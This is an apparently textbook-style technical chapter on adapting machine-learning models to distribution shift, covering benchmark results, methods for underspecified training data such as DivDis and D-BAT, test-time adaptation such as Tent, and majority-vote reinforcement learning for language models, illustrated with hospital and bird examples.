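The table shows results on the test distributions. Noisy Student is a form of self-training that trains each model to completion before updating the pseudo-labels. The pretraining column refers to SwAV for images and masked language modelling for text. In the last column, the network learned from the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples. Higher numbers are better, and a dash means no result.

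| Task and measure | Ordinary | Domain-adversarial | Basic pseudo-labels | Noisy Student | Pretraining | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, accuracy | 82.0 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| Land use, worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Animal species, F1 score | 32.2 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Wealth of an area, correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
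| Wheat heads, accuracy | 50.5 | – | 42.7 | 49.3 | – | – |
| Molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 27.5 | – | – |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | – | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Product reviews, 10th percentile | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | 53.9 | 56.4 |

Unlabelled data clearly helped on two of the eight tasks, tumour tissue and land use, and only with Noisy Student or pretraining. On the other six, ordinary training did as well or better. Animal species and toxic comments are weaker tests of the idea because their unlabelled examples did not come from the test distribution. Without those two tasks, unlabelled data clearly helped on two of the remaining six. Domain-adversarial training did not beat ordinary training on any task.

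The tumour task is the closest to the case of the two hospitals, since the network has to recognise tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no labels. Augmentation reduced the error from 29.2% to 18.0% without any test inputs, partly because random colour changes imitate differences in staining between hospitals. Pretraining on the test hospital's unlabelled slides then cut it to 8.6%. On land use, the best method gained 3 points, while true labels for the same images would have gained 24.

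Faulty code probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the same implementations beat ordinary training, with one exception, on a standard benchmark of photographs and sketches. The successful methods depended on augmentations, which work well for photographs but are less developed for text or molecules. How quickly pseudo-labels change may also matter. FixMatch updates them continually from the start of training and reached only 71.0% on the tumour task, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the continual updates hurt performance, which would be consistent with early mistakes reinforcing themselves.

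### Changing label frequencies in RLSbench

In most benchmarks, the label frequencies hardly differ between training and test data. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, started with 56 pairs of distributions from 14 data sets of images, text and tables, and resampled the test data to change these frequencies by varying amounts. They compared 13 methods on the resulting 560 pairs, training more than 30,000 models and choosing the settings without test labels.

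When label frequencies stayed similar, the adaptation methods often did better than ordinary training. When the frequencies changed severely, the image methods typically did worse than ordinary training, except for Noisy Student. The problem that Zhao and colleagues proved for aligned features therefore also affects self-training in practice. The reweighted domain-adversarial methods of Tachet des Combes and colleagues did well in their original experiments, but they also often did worse than ordinary training under severe changes.

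A simpler correction worked better. It can be added to almost any adaptation method:

1. Sample the labelled training data so that every label is equally frequent.
2. Before each pass through the data, assign pseudo-labels to the test inputs and sample them so that every pseudo-label is equally frequent.
3. Run the adaptation method on these balanced samples.
4. At the end, estimate the true label frequencies in the test data with a method for label shift, multiply the predicted probabilities by them, and rescale.

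This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large changes in label frequencies and changed it by less than half a point when there were none. No combination was best everywhere. With the correction, FixMatch had the best overall results on images, and a domain-adversarial method had the best on tabular data. On text, the best results came from ordinary training followed by step 4, which used the test inputs only to estimate the label frequencies.

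These results probably make the correction look better than it would under other kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues changed the label frequencies by sampling within each label, so their data resemble label shift, apart from the differences that already existed between the original data sets. Under covariate shift, the frequencies estimated in step 4 would be wrong, as they were for the two hospitals.

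### Starting from a better pretrained model

Part of the benefit of adaptation in older studies came from weak baselines. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) switched off all adaptation in the published code of several methods. Without it, the programs should all have had the same accuracy, but they differed considerably because of unrelated training choices. Some published gains may therefore have little to do with the test inputs.

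They then compared the methods in one framework, using five kinds of image network of similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet. For the transfer from photographs to clip art, the best adaptation method improved on ordinary training by about 9 percentage points (20% relative) with ResNet-50, the usual network in this field, and by about 4 points (7% relative) with Swin, a newer design. Swin without any adaptation reached 55.5% accuracy, slightly above the best published result for an adapted ResNet-50, 54.5%.

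Removing 75% of the unlabelled data lowered accuracy by only about 1% for every method. Kalluri and colleagues' results are compatible with the classical theory, in which more unlabelled data reduce the bound on the test error, because the extra data reduce only the bound's sampling error and not the joint error. Accuracy can therefore plateau early, though Kalluri and colleagues see this as contradicting the theory.

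Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly starts from larger pretrained models. *PAS* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well adaptation will work, summarises earlier findings that good pretraining, without any test inputs, can beat the best adaptation methods. With a modern pretrained network, older adaptation methods can outperform newer ones, no method is best on all benchmarks, and adaptation sometimes makes the result worse.

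*Unified modality separation* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, averages 71.8% accuracy without adaptation on twelve transfers between art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. In the 2020 experiments on generalised label shift, an unadapted network averaged 56.4% on a benchmark with the same four kinds of images. Unadapted CLIP does not use the benchmark's training data, so its accuracy on clip art is 51.7% whichever kind of image supplies those data. CLIP's own training set, which is much larger, may have contained many similar pictures, in which case the benchmark no longer measures a shift to something unseen.

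Adaptation can still help. *When Unsupervised Domain Adaptation meets One-class Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests how well methods detect unusual objects when the labelled training data contain only normal ones. On a transfer from rendered images to photographs, its adaptation method ranked an unusual object above a normal one 75.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for CLIP. The paper concludes that training for adaptation remains necessary, but a gain of 3.4 points in a specialised task is limited evidence for that claim.

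Extra alignment terms can also reduce performance. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) studies how to classify opinions in text, keeping a pretrained network's parameters fixed so that changes in the network aren't mistaken for an effect of adaptation. A contrastive loss pulls the features of similar examples together. Adding one to domain-adversarial or kernel alignment reduced performance with small networks.

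These recent tests cover far fewer kinds of shift than WILDS or RLSbench, and better pretraining addresses only part of the problem. It helps when a network fails to recognise a familiar disease in an unfamiliar scan, but it would not help with the single marker, because any model can already read the marker without error and the only missing information is the test hospital's disease rates.

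## Handling features that predict only in the training data

Training labels for scans may not determine which feature a network should use. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays that show the disease also show a drain. A network trained on these X-rays can learn to detect drains instead and miss untreated patients. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) calls such data underspecified because several predictors fit the training data equally well but disagree on test inputs.

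### Birds on the wrong background

Suppose the training data are 500 photographs of waterbirds, all with water in the background, and 500 of landbirds, all with land in the background. In 200 of the 1,000 unlabelled test photographs, the bird and the background don't match.

| Photograph | Training | Test | Bird classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 500 | 400 | Waterbird | Waterbird |
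| Waterbird over land | 0 | 100 | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Landbird over water | 0 | 100 | Landbird | Waterbird |
| Landbird over land | 500 | 400 | Landbird | Landbird |

Neither classifier makes any training errors, but the background classifier misclassifies 20% of the test photographs. Two more classifiers also fit the training data perfectly. One predicts "waterbird" only if both the bird and the background indicate it, and the other predicts it if either one does. Each misclassifies 10% of the test photographs.

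More training photographs of the same kind would not help choose between the four classifiers. Importance weighting and group DRO do not help either, because the training data has no mismatched examples to weight. Ordinary training tends to find the simplest classifier, which is often the one that uses the background. The test photographs show where the four classifiers disagree, but not which one is right, since the person who labelled the training data might have been interested in landscapes.

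Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They wanted systems to recognise when their training data do not settle an answer, and to ask the user only then. They retold a story about an army's neural network that was supposed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny from cloudy days.

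Taylor and colleagues discussed KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the algorithm keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, predicts only when all of them agree, and otherwise requests a label. In the bird example, it would need only two labels, one for a waterbird over land and one for a landbird over water. But they noted that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes of hypotheses, and that the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct.

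### DivDis

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, looks for a few different hypotheses within one neural network. The network has a shared body and $N$ output heads, usually two, each of which makes its own prediction. Training and selection take four steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs.
2. Update the network so that every head predicts the training labels well, while the heads' predictions on the test inputs become closer to statistically independent. Repeat from step 1 until training converges.
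3. Rank the test inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, and ask an expert to label the $m$ most disputed ones.
4. Keep the head that classifies most of these correctly.

The training objective is

$$\sum_i L_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\bigr)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr),$$

where $L_i$ is the training loss of head $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is its prediction on a test input. The second term is the mutual information between two heads, which is zero when their predictions are independent. The optional third term stops a head from giving every test input the same label. It needs expected label frequencies $p(y)$, for which the developer can use the training frequencies if these seem likely to carry over.

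Lee and colleagues aim for independent predictions instead of opposite ones because a head that always contradicts another can still use the same feature. In the bird example, the mutual information is 1 bit both for two identical heads and for two heads that always contradict each other. It is 0.28 bits for the bird and background classifiers, the lowest of any pair among the four classifiers that fit the training data.

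However, the value is not zero, because these two classifiers agree on 80% of the test photographs. The heads could reduce it further by misclassifying some photographs in which bird and background match. This probably explains why Aligned AI, a company that developed a competing method, found that DivDis works best when about half of the unlabelled images are mismatched.

To choose between heads using randomly selected test inputs, Lee and colleagues prove that

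$$m=\frac{2\,\bigl(\log 2N+\log(1/\delta)\bigr)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the two best heads. For the bird and background classifiers, this gives 219 labels at $\delta=0.05$. The formula is very cautious here, since 14 random photographs already include a mismatched one with 95% probability. If the expert labels a disputed photograph, one label is enough. A person can also choose without any test labels by looking at heat maps that show which part of a training image each head uses.

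### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model in the ordinary way. The next model has to fit the same labelled data but also pays a penalty on each test input for agreeing with the first:

$$-\log\bigl(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\bigr),$$

where $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to label $y$. If the first model has learned the background, the new one can reduce this penalty on all 200 mismatched photographs, without making any training errors, by learning to recognise the birds.

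The justification assumes that some predictor is optimal on both the training and the test distribution. In the bird example, this means a joint error of zero. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that if two binary features always equal the label in training, the new model will use whichever feature the first model ignored. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the features occur in new combinations.

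D-BAT can fail when test inputs are easy to distinguish from training inputs. If the test hospital has a different scanner, the new model can match the first model's predictions on images from the old scanner and make opposing predictions on images from the new one. It then satisfies both parts of the objective without learning anything new about the disease.

### Concept extrapolation

Aligned AI calls its approach concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the ability to safely extend a concept, feature or goal from the narrow training context in which it was defined to a more general one. The company's algorithm uses unlabelled data to produce several interpretations of the training labels and lets a person choose one.

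In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank story with photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. An ordinary classifier learned to tell the photographs apart by brightness. Their algorithm used unlabelled images to find another classifier, and the two images on which the classifiers differed most were enough to show a person which one recognised tanks. The article gives no accuracy figures.

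Aligned AI also published a benchmark, HappyFaces, in which every smiling face in the labelled data has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". An algorithm must produce one classifier for the expressions and one for the words. In the company's own comparison, which included DivDis, the best method reached 92.5% accuracy when the word and expression didn't match in 10% of the unlabelled images. An algorithm can score 75% on this benchmark with mostly random behaviour.

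*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the algorithm to an agent that learns by trial and error in a video game. In training, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. In the test levels, the coin can be anywhere and the agent gets no reward. The standard agent runs past the coin to the right-hand end. It collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, hardly more than the 55.5% for a program that always moves right.

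The algorithm used images from 50 unrewarded test levels to build two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. An agent trained to maximise the average of the two collected the coin in 65.4% of levels. This rose to 71.7% after a person picked the correct function from two images and the agent trained with it on test levels for another 100,000 steps. The original training took 200 million steps, so the extra training probably explains little of the gain.

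A developer who can vary the training data may not need such a method. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper that replicated the CoinRun failure, found that placing the coins randomly in the rightmost 20% of training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### Results on constructed and natural correlations

The following table shows results measured by each method's own developers. ACE is Aligned AI's algorithm, with the human choice included. It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check its results.

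| Method | Test | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Birds, backgrounds always matched in training, worst group | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| D-BAT | Digits, colours always matched in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| ACE | Coins, always at the right-hand end in training | 59.1% | 71.7% |
| D-BAT | Birds, backgrounds usually matched in training | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| D-BAT | Everyday objects in a new style of image | 50.4% | 51.1% |
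| D-BAT | Tumour tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |

DivDis's gains are largest where researchers made the misleading feature agree perfectly with the label in the training data. When every bird in the training images had a background that matched its label, group DRO's accuracy in the worst group was 47.1%, less than random guessing. Training two ordinary networks and choosing the better one afterwards gave 36.0%, so DivDis needs its penalty for similar predictions to succeed. With four labels from the test distribution, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

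The benefit was much smaller on the X-rays with drains, where the probability that the network ranked an untreated patient with a collapsed lung above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues obtained even this gain with unlabelled images they had selected so that half contained drains. A developer could make that selection only by checking the images for drains.

DivDis can also do worse than simpler methods when the misleading feature doesn't perfectly predict the training labels. On celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, which gives more weight to some training examples. However, JTT needed group labels for tuning and reached only 40.6% without them.

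The tumour result is the strongest evidence from real data. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from another hospital. DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student and 91.4% for pretraining in the WILDS experiments. Lee and colleagues left the pretraining result out of their comparison.

### Labels and mismatches that remain necessary

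DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need further information to choose between hypotheses, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems. D-BAT's results, for example, are for whichever of two models was more accurate on validation data. Aligned AI points out that asking a person about an image on which the hypotheses disagree is still an efficient use of their time, because the answer also corrects the interpretation of all similar images. This works only if the person can answer, and a disputed scan, unlike a picture of a waterbird, may require an expert or a second test.

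The unlabelled sample must also contain the mismatch. If one bird photograph in 1,000 is mismatched, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none. In that case, the bird and background classifiers will agree on every test input, and the developer might easily mistake this agreement for a sign that the labels are unambiguous.

The number of hypotheses, or heads, matters too. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With two heads, DivDis found too few of the four features. With four, its accuracy on the hardest feature was only 53.4%, little better than chance, compared with 68.7% for a network trained directly on that feature.

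None of these methods would help with the single marker, because no other rule fits the training data as well as the marker rule.

### Learning an unstable feature from a stable one

A feature whose meaning changes between hospitals can still be useful if the developer can work out what it means at the test hospital. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this without test labels. Its algorithm, Stable Feature Boosting, compares several training settings to find stable features, for which the probability of each label given the feature is the same everywhere. A predictor that uses only these features then provides pseudo-labels for training a second predictor on the unstable features.

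Suppose the marker is stable, so that 60% of carriers and 10% of other patients are ill in both hospitals. The unstable feature is an urgent referral from a family doctor, which depends on local practice. At the test hospital, 66% of urgent patients and 30% of the others carry the marker. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each carrier the pseudo-label "ill" with probability 60%, and each other patient with probability 10%. About 43% of urgent patients and 25% of the others are then labelled ill.
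2. Calculate how often these pseudo-labels are right. For ill patients, the proportion is $\epsilon_1=(0.4\times0.6^2+0.6\times0.1^2)/0.3=0.50$, and for healthy ones it is $\epsilon_0=(0.4\times0.4^2+0.6\times0.9^2)/0.7=0.79$.
3. Correct the pseudo-label rates for these errors, using the formula below. The disease risk is 75% for urgent patients and 12.5% for the others.
4. Combine the evidence by multiplying the odds of disease given the marker by the odds given the referral and dividing by the overall odds.

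If $u$ is the referral status and $\hat y$ the pseudo-label, the correction is

$$Q(\text{ill}\mid u)=\frac{Q(\hat y=\text{ill}\mid u)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

For an urgent carrier, the odds in step 4 are $1.5\times3\div\tfrac37=10.5$, which is a risk of 91%. The risk is 33% for other carriers, 44% for urgent non-carriers and 4% for everyone else. A rule that predicts disease only for urgent carriers has an error of 15%, compared with 22% for the marker rule.

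Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with two labels and enough unlabelled data, these probabilities are exact if three conditions hold: the stable feature is in fact stable, it carries some information about the label at the test hospital, and the two features are independent given the label. Independence means that, among patients with the same diagnosis, knowing the referral doesn't help predict the marker. Among urgent patients, the share with the pseudo-label "ill" is then $\epsilon_1$ times the share who are ill plus $1-\epsilon_0$ times the share who are healthy. Solving for the share who are ill gives the correction.

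In theory, even a weak stable feature is enough, but it makes the denominator small, which magnifies sampling errors. The denominator is 0.29 in this example, so a 1-point error in a pseudo-label rate becomes a 3.5-point error.

A violation of independence sometimes produces an impossible estimate. If family doctors had referred exactly the carriers as urgent, the correction would give them a disease risk of 135%. With an unstable marker, the estimate may be wrong but still plausible. Suppose the hospitals differ by label shift, so that 60% of test patients are ill, and that 70% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have an urgent referral. The method would then estimate the risk for urgent patients at 57%, when it is actually 91%.

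### Averaging several adapted models

Underspecification also affects test-time adaptation. Many such methods reduce the entropy of a model's predictions on the test inputs, which makes the predictions more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (July 2026), Shamsi, Guo and colleagues ran one of these methods, DeYO, five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of only 34.6%, so a developer could not have used entropy to pick the most accurate run.

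Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the network's normalisation layers at once, with different optimiser settings, and average their predictions. A penalty keeps the copies from becoming too similar. It can apply to their predictions, their parameters or how they respond to small changes in the input, and the last worked best.

The reported improvements were 3–4% when several kinds of image corruption were mixed, 2–3% when images arrived one at a time, and 1–2.5% when label frequencies changed. In the one-at-a-time test, averaging several copies alone improved accuracy by 2.23% over DeYO for one of the two networks, so the penalty may add little there.

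Averaging the models' predictions removes the need for a person to choose between the models, but it does not identify the right one. If a photograph shows a bird against a mismatched background, averaging the predictions of a confident bird classifier and a confident background classifier gives a probability close to 50%.

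## Updating the model while it is in use

A hospital may have to start using a model before it has collected a useful sample of its own scans. It can then adapt the model as scans arrive. The methods that change the model least replace a few stored averages, while others keep training part or all of the network for as long as it is in use.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each internal signal $z$ on a common scale:

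$$\bar z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad z'=\gamma\,\bar z+\beta.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal over a batch of images, and the network stores their running averages. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are learned parameters. If the test images are darker or noisier than the training images, the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer match the signal. The simplest adaptation replaces them with the values for the current test batch, which requires no training.

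This would help with the drifting laboratory device from the earlier example, whose readings lie between 0 and 4 for healthy patients and between 6 and 10 for ill ones. If half of the patients are ill, the mean reading is 5, which is also the cut-off. When the device drifts by 3 units, the mean of a new batch is about 8, and a cut-off at the mean separates the patients correctly again. Self-training needed readings from the intermediate stages of the drift to correct the cut-off.

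The correction assumes that the device, not the patients, changed the mean. If a batch contains only healthy patients and the device has not drifted, the mean is 2, and the model classifies half of them as ill. Small batches are also a problem because the cut-off can move by only 1 unit before it causes errors, and the mean of four readings has a standard error of 1.6 units. With 100 readings, the standard error is 0.3 units.

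The same thing can go wrong with the marker. Suppose the training hospital's model normalises the marker and then applies logistic regression. The marker has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 there, so carriers get the value 2 and other patients get −0.5, and the model predicts disease risks of 60% and 10%. Normalising with the test hospital's mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.49 changes these values to 1.22 and −0.82. The same regression now predicts risks of 40% and 7%, so the model classifies everybody as healthy, as it did with perfect alignment. Giving a feature the same mean and standard deviation in both hospitals is a rough kind of alignment, and it cancels the rise in carriers as if it were a measurement fault.

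### Minimising entropy with Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recompute the statistics and also train $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Their loss is the average entropy of the predictions for a batch of $m$ test inputs,

$$H=-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_y p(y\mid x_j)\log p(y\mid x_j),$$

which is zero when the model is certain about every input and highest when it gives all labels equal probability. For each batch, Tent takes four steps:

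1. Recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and make the predictions.
2. Calculate the average entropy of these predictions.
3. Replace $\gamma$ by $\gamma-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$ and $\beta$ by $\beta-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\beta$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Use the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the next batch.

The justification is empirical. On a set of artificially corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption raised the entropy.

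To see what one step does, let $s$ be the model's log-odds that a patient is ill, so that the predicted risk is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of the entropy is $-s\,p(1-p)$, and a step changes the score to

$$s+\eta\,s\,p(1-p).$$

For a carrier with a predicted risk of 60%, $s$ is 0.405. With $\eta=1$, the step adds 0.097 and the risk rises to 62.3%.

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
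| Predicted disease risk | 60% | 62.3% |
| Log loss if the carrier is ill (model right) | 0.511 | 0.473 |
| Log loss if the carrier is healthy (model wrong) | 0.916 | 0.976 |

The formula does not include the label, so the step is the same in both cases. After ten steps, the predicted risk is 90%. If the true rate among carriers is 60%, the average log loss has risen from 0.67 to 0.98.

A step on one patient's score alone never changes the final guess, because it moves positive scores up and negative scores down. Tent can correct mistakes only because all inputs share $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so confident predictions about some inputs also move the scores of others. This can also create mistakes, depending on which parameters the developer makes adjustable. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is a number added to every patient's score. At the test hospital, the carriers push this number up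 with a strength of $0.4\times0.097=0.04$, and the other patients push it down with a strength of $0.6\times0.198=0.12$. The number therefore falls, and after five steps the carriers' score is negative too. The model now calls everybody healthy, which is wrong for 30% of patients under covariate shift and for 60% under label shift. If the model can also multiply all scores by a common factor, the guesses stay the same and only the confidence grows.

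Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, state that minimising entropy relies on two assumptions. The first is that every input has one clear label, so that the boundary between the labels can run where there are few inputs. The second is that the original model is already close to that boundary. The marker violates the first assumption because 40% of carriers in the training hospital are healthy. The second matters for the laboratory device. Suppose the score is the reading minus the cut-off, the stored statistics are kept, and half of the patients are ill. If the device has drifted by 2 units, entropy steps raise the cut-off from 5 to 7, the middle of the new gap, but if it has drifted by 3 units, they lower the cut-off until the model classifies every patient as ill.

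ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Recomputing the statistics gave an average error of 49.9% on these images, and Tent reduced this to 44.0%. But Tent raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% when the test images were photographs of house numbers. A method that trained on both kinds of images had an error of 38.7%.

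### Training on an auxiliary task

Test-time training, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2019, updates the model using a self-supervised task instead of the model's own predictions. The network has a shared body and two heads, one for the main task and one for a self-supervised task like those used in pretraining, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The developer trains both heads on the training data. During use, the self-supervised task continues on the test inputs, and its loss updates only the shared body, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes. The main head stays fixed and receives the updated features.

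The method requires control over the original training, so a hospital cannot apply it to a finished model it has bought. It also assumes that features which help with the exercise help with the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues warn that too much progress on the exercise can harm the main task. They compared the methods on small photographs with the most severe corruptions, in versions with 10 and 100 categories:

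| Method | Error, 10 categories | Error, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New normalisation statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Test-time training | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 18.3% | 38.9% |

Most of Tent's gain came from the normalisation statistics alone, which account for 23.5 of its 26.5 points with ten categories. Noise and blur change the scale of a network's internal signals, which new statistics correct, so these tests suit the method unusually well. They are weaker evidence that it can handle shifts in which the patients themselves differ.

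### Long streams

A car may drive through sun, rain and night in one trip, and its model gets no signal when the conditions change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) defines continual adaptation for such cases. The model processes each batch once, usually with a single update, and has no access to its training data. The two main dangers are forgetting, when updates destroy what the model learned in training, and error accumulation, when early mistakes lead to worse pseudo-labels, which cause further mistakes.

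One remedy is to filter the inputs. EATA updates only on inputs with entropy below a threshold, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). SAR also looks for parameters where small changes have little effect on the entropy. Filtering helps if the uncertain predictions are the harmful ones. But in the marker example, it would remove the carriers from the updates, and the remaining patients would push the carriers' score below zero after three steps instead of five.

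Other methods take pseudo-labels from a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the adapting network's parameters. One bad batch therefore has little effect on the pseudo-labels, but a long run of bad batches still moves the average. A developer can also penalise changes to parameters that were important in training, or occasionally reset some parameters to their original values.

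The simplest protection is to reset the whole model periodically. In the marker example, resetting it every four steps would keep it from going wrong, but nobody could know to choose four without labels. In 2023, Press and colleagues compared continual methods with a model that returned to its original parameters at fixed intervals, and on long streams the reset model did at least as well. Maharana and colleagues' formal definition of the task rules out resets, but a hospital has no reason to follow that restriction.

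The most extreme failure is collapse, in which the model gives every input the same label. Collapse is always a risk when the loss is entropy, because giving every input the same label with complete certainty reduces entropy to zero, its minimum. It is more likely when nearly all inputs in a batch have the same label, as may happen when a video camera records hundreds of similar images in a row. Slowly changing label frequencies are harder to notice, because each batch looks much like the previous one while the normalisation statistics adapt to changes in the patients instead of the equipment. Even current work on continual adaptation often leaves out changes in label frequency. Maharana and colleagues, for example, restrict their 2026 survey to covariate shift.

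Published results also depend on settings such as the step size, which researchers can tune with a benchmark's labels. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on images with only mild noise, using a suitable step size and then a very large one. With the very large step size, the model soon gave every image the same label. A user tracking the entropy of the predictions would have had no warning, because this kind of collapse lowers entropy. Anyone who can place inputs in the stream can also steer the updates, as Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) demonstrate in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*.

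### Majority votes as rewards for language models

Language models can also learn from unlabelled test questions. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely, and let the model's most frequent answer decide the reward:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give 32 of the sampled answers a reward of 1 if they match this label and 0 otherwise.
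4. Update the model on these rewards, and repeat with the next question.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training separately on each test. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
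| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics were large. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did nearly as well as when it trained on the true answers. After training, single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote. The Qwen model that improved most in mathematics became slightly worse at science.

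Part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit, rather than from better reasoning. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Such a small difference suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting it. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) with a limit of 3,072, and after training they averaged 624.

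The experiments also differ from ordinary use because Zuo and colleagues trained on the same questions many times (80 passes for AIME 2024). They left streams of new questions to future work.

Rewards based on a majority vote can be mostly correct even when the vote is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered. For example, if every answer in a sample is wrong and the most common one makes up 17%, the other 83% correctly receive no reward. But the share of correct rewards overstates how well the method works, since every positive reward in such a sample goes to a wrong answer.

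### When the vote reinforces errors

If a question has two possible answers and each sampled answer is right with probability 60%, a majority of 9 votes is wrong 27% of the time and a majority of 65 votes about 5% of the time. If each sampled answer is right with probability 40%, these figures rise to 73% and 95%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors due to chance from errors due to bias for $m$ votes. If the probability of a right answer is at least $\tfrac12+g$, the vote is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2mg^2}$. If it is at most $\tfrac12-g$, the vote is wrong with probability at least $1-e^{-2mg^2}$. More votes remove the effect of chance but leave the bias, which a developer generally cannot detect without outside supervision, because a confident wrong majority looks just like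 a confident right one.

Their own method therefore addresses only the chance element. When the vote on a question is divided, it gives more weight to pairs of answers that the current model already ranks in the same order as the vote. They call this distributionally robust, but the adversary in DRO does the opposite, giving more weight to examples with a high loss. The method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

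Training then makes the most common answer more likely, whether or not it is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that one fully optimised round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the constant is 2 and the answer starts at 40%, its probability rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Steps that minimise entropy have a similar effect on a single prediction.

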